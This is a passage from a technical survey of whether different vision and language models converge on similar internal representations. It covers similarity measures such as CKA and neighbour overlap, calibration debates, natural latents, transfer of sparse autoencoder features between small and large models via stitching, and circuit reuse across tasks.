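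Huh and colleagues surveyed earlier studies and also compared vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model, then checked whether both models placed the same items close together. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with the vision models. A language model trained only on text has never processed an image, so this suggests that both models learned something about the world that the images and captions describe. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers still have no consensus on what the representations would converge to.

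### Two measures of similarity

Similarity measures for whole representation spaces compare how each model relates the same inputs to one another, for example by the distances between their representations. They therefore work for models of different widths, and rotating one of the spaces doesn't change the result.

Take six inputs and two models that represent each input by a single number:

| | wolf | dog | cat | bicycle | car | lorry |
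|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6 | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | −3 | −6 | −5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap starts from the set $N_k(i)$ of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$. It is the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all $n$ inputs:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

With $k = 1$, the wolf's nearest neighbour is the dog in model A and the cat in model B, so the wolf scores 0. Only the cat and the bicycle have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. With $k = 2$, each item's neighbours in both models are the other two items in its category, so the overlap is 1. Both models group the items into the same two categories but arrange them differently within each category, and $k$ determines whether the score reflects the shared categories or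 the different arrangements.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also takes the size of the similarities into account. For each model, one subtracts the average vector from all the others and computes the inner product of every pair of inputs. This gives a table of similarities, $K$. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\|K^A\|\,\|K^B\|}$$

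The positions above already average zero, and the inner product of two single numbers is their product, so the entry for wolf and dog is 30 in model A and 18 in model B. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding the results gives 15,876. Each table has length 140, so CKA is $15{,}876/140^2 = 0.81$.

Neighbour overlap and CKA can differ greatly. A model C could keep all of model A's distances in the same order but even them out until the six inputs are almost equally far apart. Its neighbour overlap with model A would be 1 for any $k$, but its CKA would be only about 0.45. Even that score is no better than chance, because when all inputs are about equally far apart, pairing them with the wrong inputs of model A barely changes it.

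### Inflation from width and depth

Because of this problem with chance levels, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that unrelated representations can have a high CKA, and that this chance level rises with the models' width relative to the number of inputs. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give the chance level as $\sqrt{r_A r_B}/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. Models A and B each vary in one direction, so their chance level is $1/5 = 0.2$. Model C varies about equally in five, so its chance level with A or B is $\sqrt{5}/5 = 0.45$. For neighbour overlap, the chance level with $k$ neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 1% with 10 neighbours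 and 1,024 inputs.

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they usually score every pair of layers and report the highest result. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. With more pairs, the highest score that arises by chance tends to be higher, so deeper models can look more alike even when their representations are no more similar.

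Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by calibration. They shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random one, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. The value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, they also take the highest score after each shuffle, so that the threshold accounts for choosing the best pair.

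They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images as Huh and colleagues had. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. They present the result as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not as proof that it does not occur.

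### Larger collections of inputs

Even the neighbour result may show agreement only on broad categories. Among 1,024 varied images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some have little to do with the image because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to a million and then to 15 million items. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more candidates, the two models might make different but reasonable matches. A vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one for the same make of car.

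When Koepke and colleagues instead set $k$ to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The choice of $k$ also affected the trend that had inspired the original hypothesis, in which stronger language models agreed better with vision models. Among a million items, stronger language models agreed better with the vision model when $k$ was 1% of the collection, but not when $k$ was 10 items. Recent language models also agreed with vision models less than the earlier trend predicted from their scores on reasoning benchmarks. The trend partly held when Koepke and colleagues measured skill by text prediction or commonsense completion.

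Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test finer. Koepke and colleagues also describe the test as finer, so the two groups differ mainly in what they infer from it. The larger collection cannot explain the whole drop, because two models of the same modality (both vision or both language) kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language models rose as captions became more detailed, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models.

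### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores exact distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. For $n$ inputs, each model's tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

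This score remained above chance in all 204 pairs of vision and language models after calibration, and it generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if the two models disagreed about its length. With normalised distances $D_A$ and $D_B$, the weight is

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{t}\right)$$

where a smaller $t$ is stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one model keeps a weight of 0.91 at $t = 1$ but only 0.39 at $t = 0.1$. At that stricter setting, the tree measure kept 35% of its original value and neighbour overlap kept 39%. Some loss is inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. The more informative finding is that the rise with model size also flattened on both measures as the test became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations at both scales, and much less on distances.

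The tree may capture less global structure than it appears to. In the small example, model A's tree links each input to the next one along the line. Four of its five links join an input to its nearest neighbour, and the fifth, between cat and bicycle, joins the animals to the vehicles. Model B's tree joins the two groups through wolf and lorry instead. The two links that the models share, dog–cat and bicycle–car, are both nearest-neighbour links. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains every nearest-neighbour link (if no two distances are equal). In the vision and language models they tested, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but they showed no established trend with model size. Most of the evidence for global agreement in relations is therefore the neighbour evidence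 measured another way.

### Whether calibration removes a real signal

Shi and colleagues also argue that the calibration method can erase a trend. The reported score comes from the best-matching pair of layers, but the threshold tends to follow the pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the same pair. Suppose a small language model has a raw CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger one has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the larger model scores lower despite its better raw match.

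They measured how CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. The figures below are rank correlations between CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models. A value of 1 means that CKA always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
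| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed, weakened or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the fourth family, the raw score grew faster and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at mid-depth or at the end of the model, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families.

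This reopens the question of global convergence. But the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results rest on three model sizes each, and the scores of three models would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. At mid-depth in BLOOMZ, normalising the vectors differently changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92. The evidence supports agreement between vision and language models on broad categories, but it is still unclear whether their overall geometry becomes more alike with size.

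### Agreement between language models

Most of this dispute is about whether vision models match language models, which is a harder case than whether language models match each other. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models from different families on captions of images from the same category, such as one breed of dog. They ranked the distances between the captions in each model, and the rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. Neighbour overlap between the copies hardly changed as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items, while overlap between vision and language models fell by about 90%.

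The case that language models share a common space is therefore much stronger than the wider dispute suggests. However, image captions are a narrow sample of text, and we can infer little from them about how models represent code, arithmetic or a refusal to answer.

### Natural latents

Similarity scores describe only the models that researchers have tested. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask when an agent is guaranteed to be able to translate its concepts into another agent's. They treat a concept as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a probabilistic model uses to explain observed data. The units of a sparse autoencoder are also called latents, but that is a different sense of the word.

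Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a model of the same environment. They divide what they observe into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assign the same probabilities to every outcome, but their latent variables may differ. Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent variable $\Lambda$ to account for everything that connects the two parts:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

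A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent of two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$. The second, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable region of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once it is known, the detailed state of one region provides almost no information about that of a distant one.

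The central theorem states that Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. Naturalness is enough because Bob's variable mediates between the two parts, so all the information they share must pass through it. Alice's variable can be worked out from either part, so it consists of shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it.

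The converse depends on Bob being free to choose his latent variable. He could choose $X_1$ itself, because it trivially accounts for its own connection with $X_2$, so Alice's variable must be a function of $X_1$. He could also choose $X_2$, so her variable must be a function of $X_2$ too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The guarantee can fail with two inaccurate thermometers in one room. If their errors are independent, the true temperature accounts for the correlation between the readings, so it mediates between them. But neither reading determines it exactly, so if Bob's latent variable is the first reading, Alice cannot recover the true temperature from it.

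The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first. The second batch almost always has the same majority side, so seeing it leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side.

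Applying the result to language models requires strong assumptions. The theorem allows for some error in mediation and redundancy but not for disagreement in predictions, and two models of different sizes assign different probabilities to the same text. Some environments have no natural latent. Where one does exist, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, which could be far too complicated for a linear map or a probe to find. It also doesn't show that a trained network represents the variable. Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal reason to expect that it would. They argue that a system with limited capacity should tend to use a natural latent because it is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts. They cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks converge in practice, but the later studies have narrowed those results.

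### Why a common space would not give a common dictionary

If the distance between every pair of inputs were the same in two models, every measure above would give a perfect score, and one model's activations would be a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other's. A researcher could reverse that change and get two identical sets of activations. But autoencoders trained on identical activations from different seeds often learn different latents, so even complete convergence would not determine which dictionary to use.

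Shi and colleagues describe a related ambiguity, in which two models can give the same outputs but have different distances between their representations. If a model's last step multiplies its representation $h$ by a matrix $W$, then replacing $h$ with $Vh$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves the outputs unchanged for any invertible matrix $V$. In linear autoencoders, which have no activation rule, the random starting point determined which of these equivalent solutions ordinary training reached. None of 48 pairs of runs matched closely on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite amount of training data. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, runs matched reliably once there was enough data. By analogy, Shi and colleagues expect the starting point and the penalties in a sparse autoencoder's training to decide whether its individual directions recur, but they have not tested this.

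Similar internal structure is also not enough to establish what a representation is about, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). If two models respond the same way to dogs and to wolves seen at a distance, their agreement doesn't show whether the right label is "dog" or "dog or distant wolf".

A low similarity score would not rule out shared features, because CKA mostly reflects the few directions in which activations vary most. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of images and captions, three directions accounted for 80% of CKA's weight. Two models could therefore share thousands of rarely active features with almost no effect on the score.

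## Which features small and large models have in common

Even if a small and a large model arrange their activations in similar ways, their dictionaries may not contain the same latents. Researchers have compared dictionaries across model sizes by pairing latents that are active on the same text, and by using a learned linear map, called a stitch, to move a dictionary from one model to the other.

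### Matching latents by their activations

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared separately trained dictionaries for pairs of models that use the same tokens. They ran the same text through both models and recorded every latent's activation on every token. They then paired each latent in the smaller model's dictionary with the one in the larger model's dictionary whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

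This procedure gives every latent a best match, even if it has no real counterpart, so Lan and colleagues filtered the pairs. They dropped those with a correlation below 0.1, those whose strongest tokens were punctuation, spaces or padding, and those with no word in common among their five strongest tokens. They also dropped cases in which several latents had the same partner. About 10% to 30% of the pairs remained, typically 20%, or about 3,300 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

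The next step was to check whether the matched latents are arranged alike. Lan and colleagues put the decoder directions of each model in a table, with matched latents in the same row, and compared the two tables using two measures:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the distance between every two rows within a table and correlates the ranking of these distances with the ranking in the other table. Suppose the directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close together in one model and far from the direction for "volcano". RSA is higher if the same is true in the other model.
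- Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards directions in which the rows vary little. It then looks for weighted sums of the columns in each table that correlate as strongly as possible, and averages these correlations. It is more permissive than RSA because the weights can stretch a space as well as rotate it.

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, which is about four times larger. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, and other pairs of middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71. Early layers scored about 0.35, and layer 39 of the larger model averaged 0.37. RSA followed the same pattern but peaked at only 0.22. When Son and colleagues let several latents share a partner, the SVCCA peak fell to 0.69. Lan and colleagues got similar scores for one pair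 of middle layers in the same two models, with an SVCCA of 0.70 and an RSA of 0.195.

Both groups compared these scores with the scores of randomly shuffled pairs. In Son and colleagues' tests, shuffled pairs had an average SVCCA of at most 0.034, so the unshuffled pairs scored far above chance. Lan and colleagues also compared dictionaries for Pythia-70m with those for a copy of the model with random weights. Only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters, and their scores were very low. The similarity therefore depends on what the models learned and doesn't come from the text alone.

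These baselines test the arrangement of the whole set of pairs, though, and a set can score well even if many of its pairs match poorly. Matched latents can also be highly correlated when SVCCA is low. In Son and colleagues' results, the correlation between matched latents was among the highest for layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one, although layer 39 had low SVCCA scores. Lan and colleagues note that pairs with an average correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA of only 0.03. The finding that middle layers are most alike is therefore about how latents are arranged, while a shared vocabulary depends more on how well each latent matches its partner.

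Agreement also varies by subject. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 pairs of latents for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, while 46 pairs for nature had 0.50. Both scores are well above the chance level, which is higher for such small groups, about 0.12 to 0.15 here. Between the two Gemma-2 models, latents for countries and people combined scored 0.03, below their shuffled baseline of 0.13.

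### The missing control

The 20% of pairs that survive filtering isn't an estimate of how many features two models share. The filters remove punctuation latents, which both models may well have. They also remove many-to-one matches, some of which could be real cases of one feature corresponding to several. The text sample for the Gemma models was only 22,500 tokens, so a latent that is active once in 100,000 tokens would usually not appear. But a correlation of just over 0.1 passes the correlation filter. When Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-2 9B with its chat version, only 22% of the pairs survived on average, about the same as between models of different sizes.

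The match rate between models of different sizes is hard to interpret without the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Suppose 36% of latents match between a 2B and a 9B model. If dictionaries trained with different seeds match at 40% within each model, the difference in size accounts for little of the mismatch. If they match at 90% within each model, size accounts for most of the mismatch. Earlier experiments comparing seeds and activation rules show that either case is possible.

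Lan and colleagues ran a partial version of this control. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70m had an average SVCCA of 0.376. For a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the score was 0.94. They attribute the low Pythia score partly to short training, since these dictionaries were trained on 100 million tokens and the public ones on about 8 billion. Still, it is hard to say whether 0.73 between two Gemma models is high or low when scores for two dictionaries from the same model range from 0.38 to 0.94.

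Neither group reports this control for the Gemma-2 pair. Paulo and Belrose learned that the public Gemma dictionaries all started from the same seed, so running the control would require training new dictionaries for both models.

### Moving a dictionary with a stitch

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, avoid training a second dictionary. They learn one map up, from the small model to the large one, and one map down. If $x_S$ and $x_L$ are the two models' activations for the same token, the maps are

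$$T_\uparrow(x_S) = U x_S + u, \qquad T_\downarrow(x_L) = D x_L + v$$

where $U$ and $D$ are matrices and $u$ and $v$ are constant offsets. Training fits both maps at once by minimising

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \text{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(x_S),\, x_L\big) + \text{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(x_L),\, x_S\big)\\ &+ \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x_S)),\, x_S\big) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(x_L)),\, x_L\big)\end{aligned}$$

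MSE is the mean squared error. The terms in the first line train each map to predict the other model's activation. The terms in the second line penalise any change in an activation when it is mapped to the other model and back. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, which gives both lines equal weight. They trained the maps on web text, and paired each layer of the small model with the layer of the large model that had the highest SVCCA score.

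To use the small model's dictionary on the large model, Chen and colleagues map $x_L$ down, apply the dictionary and map the result back up. With $b_{\text{dec}}$ as the constant that the decoder adds, the rebuilt activation is

$$\hat{x}_L = U\big[W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(Dx_L + v) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) + b_{\text{dec}}\big] + u$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\hat{x}_L = (UW_{\text{dec}})\,\sigma\big((W_{\text{enc}}D)\,x_L + (W_{\text{enc}}v + b_{\text{enc}})\big) + (Ub_{\text{dec}} + u)$$

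This is an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the large model. Its encoder is $W_{\text{enc}}D$, its decoder is $UW_{\text{dec}}$, and the two remaining brackets are its biases. Each latent keeps its index, and its new decoder direction is the old one multiplied by $U$.

Chen and colleagues tested the maps by running the first part of one model, mapping its activations into a second model, and running the rest of that model to predict the next token. The table gives the next-token loss for three pairs of models and the increase over the second model's normal loss. The last two rows give the unexplained variance of a dictionary on the small model and of the same dictionary after it was transferred to the large one.

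| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small to large | 3.99 (+27%) | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.28 (+39%) |
| Large to small | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |
| Large to small and back | 3.29 (+4.7%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) | 2.66 (+13%) |
| Unexplained variance, original | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
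| Unexplained variance, moved up | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

A loss of 2.36 corresponds to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.28 to choosing among about 27, so moving activations from Gemma-2 2B to 9B makes predictions substantially worse.

Chen and colleagues attribute the upward losses to the weaker model, since its activations can't contain information it never computed. That fits GPT-2, where the stitched model does about as well as the small model alone. But in the Gemma pair, the stitched model's loss is 3.28, much worse than the small model's 2.52. The small model's remaining layers reach 2.52 from the same activations, so those activations contain the information needed for that loss. The linear map doesn't convert it into a form the larger model's later layers can use.

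### The rank limit

A dictionary moved up can only produce vectors in part of the large model's space. Suppose the small model has two dimensions and the large one has three, and the map up adds a zero as the third entry while the map down drops that entry. The direction $d_3 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ from the first section becomes $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$. Given the activation vector $(1.8,\ 2.4,\ 2.0)$, the moved latent has an activation of 3.0 and rebuilds $(1.8,\ 2.4,\ 0)$. The third entry is lost, and adding more latents from the small model would not restore it.

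With real maps, the lost dimensions needn't be the last ones, but there are just as many of them. Activations have 2,304 entries in Gemma-2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2 9B. The reconstructions of a dictionary moved from the 2B model to the 9B model can therefore vary in at most $2{,}304/3{,}584 = 64\%$ of the larger model's dimensions, which leaves at least 1,280 that it can't rebuild. Its encoder is limited in the same way, so two activations that differ only in directions discarded by the map to the smaller model produce the same latents.

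The limit explains only part of the poor reconstruction. In the Pythia pair, the dictionary can reach 512 of 768 dimensions, or 67%, a slightly larger share than in the Gemma pair. Yet its unexplained variance rises by 0.35, compared with 0.21 for Gemma. The round trip in the table also supports this. Mapping the 9B model's activations down and back forces them through 2,304 dimensions and raises the loss by 13%, while starting from the 2B model's own activations raises it by 39%.

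Further training removes the limit, because it can shift the decoder directions out of the smaller space. Chen and colleagues used moved dictionaries as starting points for new ones on Pythia-160m. These reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than dictionaries started from random weights, even counting the compute used for the stitch. They repeated the experiment on the GPT-2 pair, but not on Gemma. During training, the latents turned less from their initial directions than those in a randomly initialised dictionary, which means many of them started near their final directions.

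The method saves computation only if a dictionary for the small model already exists, as in public collections. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full training run takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations for Pythia-70m and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for Pythia-160m. Even halving the larger run would save only $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, fewer than the smaller run takes. For small dictionaries, the computation needed for the stitch can cancel the saving.

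### Which kinds of feature carry over

Chen and colleagues divided the latents of GPT-2 small into structural and semantic groups. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its structure but changing its meaning, so that a list of fruit might become a list of animals. Latents active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and those active on only some, such as one for food, counted as semantic.

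To measure transfer, they compared each latent with its moved copy in GPT-2 medium. For every token, they multiplied the latent's activation by its direct effect on the score of the actual next token. They then correlated these products between the two models. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, while the structure of language takes up about the same space at every size. Another possible explanation is that the stitch is trained to minimise average error, which gives most weight to large and frequent variations in the activations. A latent for a rare subject could therefore transfer badly even if the larger model represents that subject clearly.

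Their steering experiments give a clear example of this. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on English text from the average activations on text in that language. They tested the vectors on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language.

| Language | 2B model, own vector | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector moved up from 2B |
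|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |

The figures are the shares of responses in the target language. Both models have a direction that reliably produces Greek, but the stitch doesn't carry one to the other. Languages that were more common in the stitch's training text generally transferred better, so the failure may come from the stitch rather than from a difference between the models. For French, by contrast, the moved vector works much better than the 9B model's own. The 9B model's own vectors for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese also failed. Averaging over languages therefore makes the moved vectors look better relative to the model's own than they would if those had worked for every language.

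Probes gave a similar result for the Pythia pair. Chen and colleagues fitted probes to a few latents on the small model and applied them unchanged to the same latents in the moved dictionary. The probes usually did better than probes on random latents, but they did badly on tasks involving programming code or the language of a text. When refitted on the large model, they were nearly as accurate as probes on that model's own dictionary. The moved latents contained the relevant information, but they had to be combined differently than in the small model's probes.

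A few latents also kept a specialised role. Chen and colleagues identified two "entropy features" in GPT-2 small, which have large activations and point mostly in directions that hardly affect the model's output scores directly. The features kept both properties when moved. Another latent in GPT-2 small effectively switches off an attention head, a component that draws information from other tokens, by making it attend more to the first token. The moved copy did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but had the opposite effect elsewhere in the model.

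### What a larger model adds

A larger model could divide the same content more finely, represent content that the smaller one lacks, or do both. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, which is consistent with all three possibilities. Dictionaries moved from the small model to the large one can't show which is true, because they contain only the small model's latents and so can't reveal content that only the large model represents.

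Comparing feature counts doesn't show which features small and large models share either, because the count depends heavily on the method. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, counted a latent as interpretable if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an ordinary TopK dictionary for one layer produced 2,916 such latents. Their own method, which takes each token's activation from the layer that most affects the prediction, produced 5,319. Both counts are for the same model, so the difference of about 2,400 came from the method.

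Such counts are also hard to compare between model sizes. Models of different sizes often belong to different families, and researchers may train their dictionaries with different numbers of active latents. The threshold may also favour larger models. Zeng and colleagues rescale each activation vector so that its entries have a standard deviation of 1, which makes its length the square root of the number of entries, or about 45 for a model with 2,048 entries and 64 for one with 4,096. With the same number of active latents, each latent would typically need a larger value in the wider model and so would pass a fixed threshold of 15 more easily.

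A stitch would allow a more direct test, because it would move the small model's dictionary into the large model's space, where researchers could apply Leask and colleagues' method. They would add the large model's latents to the moved dictionary to separate those that carry new information from those that overlap with latents already there and may be finer versions of them. The result would depend on the quality of the stitch, since any feature it failed to carry over would look new.

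### Family and scale

Most of the pairs above come from one family, so their similarity could reflect shared training data and methods. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares models from six families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 20 emotions and a neutral category, Jeong averaged a model's activations over short passages and subtracted the average for all 21 categories. Jeong then computed the distances between the resulting vectors in each model and correlated the rankings of those distances between models, as in RSA.

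Five of the families agreed closely, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The highest correlation was between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are from the same family but differ in size by a factor of 2.7. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, from different families, reached 0.81. This suggests that family matters somewhat, but the data include only one comparison of two sizes within a family. That comparison doesn't isolate size, because the two Llama models also belong to different generations.

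The sixth family's base model, Gemma-3 1B, correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. Its activations all point in nearly the same direction, and Jeong considers the comparison unreliable for such a model. The low score therefore isn't good evidence that the smallest models lack the shared arrangement. The high scores are based on averages for common concepts, which could agree even if the models' dictionaries shared few latents.

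In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained dictionaries on four diffusion language models, which generate text by refining all positions in parallel. These models cover a much larger range of sizes, from 124 million to 8 billion parameters. The two small models had the same architecture and training data but different training losses, and the average cosine similarity of their features was only 0.08. One of them was trained with the same type of loss as the two large models. Its features had an average similarity of 0.23 with those of the large model 56 times its size, and 0.15 with those of the one 64 times its size.

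Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training loss shapes features more than architecture or size does. The contrast is suggestive, but only one pair isolates the loss, and all the average cosines are far below the 0.7 threshold used in studies that compare random seeds. The best matches between the small model and the two large ones reached only 0.54 and 0.47. Cosines between models of different widths also depend on how researchers map the features into a common space. The figures are better evidence of a difference in degree between these models than of a shared set of features.

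Evidence on still larger models concerns other parts of the network. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) argues that laboratories should release small versions of their largest models so that outsiders can develop safety methods on them. It cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that the distances between token embeddings were nearly the same across models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, with correlations above 0.9. An embedding is the vector a model assigns to a token before any layer has processed it, so this result is little evidence about features that depend on context. Lee and colleagues also moved steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they had effects similar to the larger model's own vectors.

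Upadhyay and colleagues also claim that features correspond nearly one-to-one between models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, citing Bricken and colleagues (2023). According to Lan and colleagues, that work compared features between two one-layer toy models, which is much weaker support for moving safety methods to the largest systems. The latent-by-latent comparisons of small and large Gemma models include no model above 9 billion parameters.

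## Whether a feature plays the same part in different tasks

Researchers need a rule for matching latents when they compare two models, but not when they compare two tasks within one model, because the model's components are the same for both tasks and the same dictionary can be used to analyse them. They can therefore check directly whether a given head, neuron or latent contributes to each task.

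Changing the task changes what the model must compute, while changing only the inputs does not. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested both kinds of change. Answering "2 * 1 + 3" and answering "two times one plus three" require the same sum on different text. Writing "2 * 1 + 3" out in words is a different task on the same expression. Reuse across tasks would mean that the model uses some of the same parts to do the sum and to write the expression in words.

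### Finding the parts a task depends on

Most of this research compares circuits. A circuit is the smallest part of a model's network of components that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. The components are usually attention heads and feedforward blocks, and the connections between them are called edges.

To find a circuit, researchers write pairs of inputs with one difference that changes the answer. In the indirect object task, the clean input might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In the corrupted input, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". Researchers run the model on the clean input but replace one component's output with its output on the corrupted input. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls, that component contributed to it. Large studies usually estimate these effects from gradients, because testing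 every component separately takes too long.

To check a circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it. If $m$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the whole model scores 4 on the clean input and −4 on the corrupted one, and 2.4 when only the circuit is intact. The faithfulness is $6.4/8 = 0.8$. To measure cross-task faithfulness, researchers can keep the circuit for one task intact and measure performance on another. Overlap only counts the parts two circuits share.

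### Early evidence of reuse

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for the indirect object task and for a task called Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt describes three objects and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 attention heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) are in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and "mover heads" then copy a word from the prompt into the answer.

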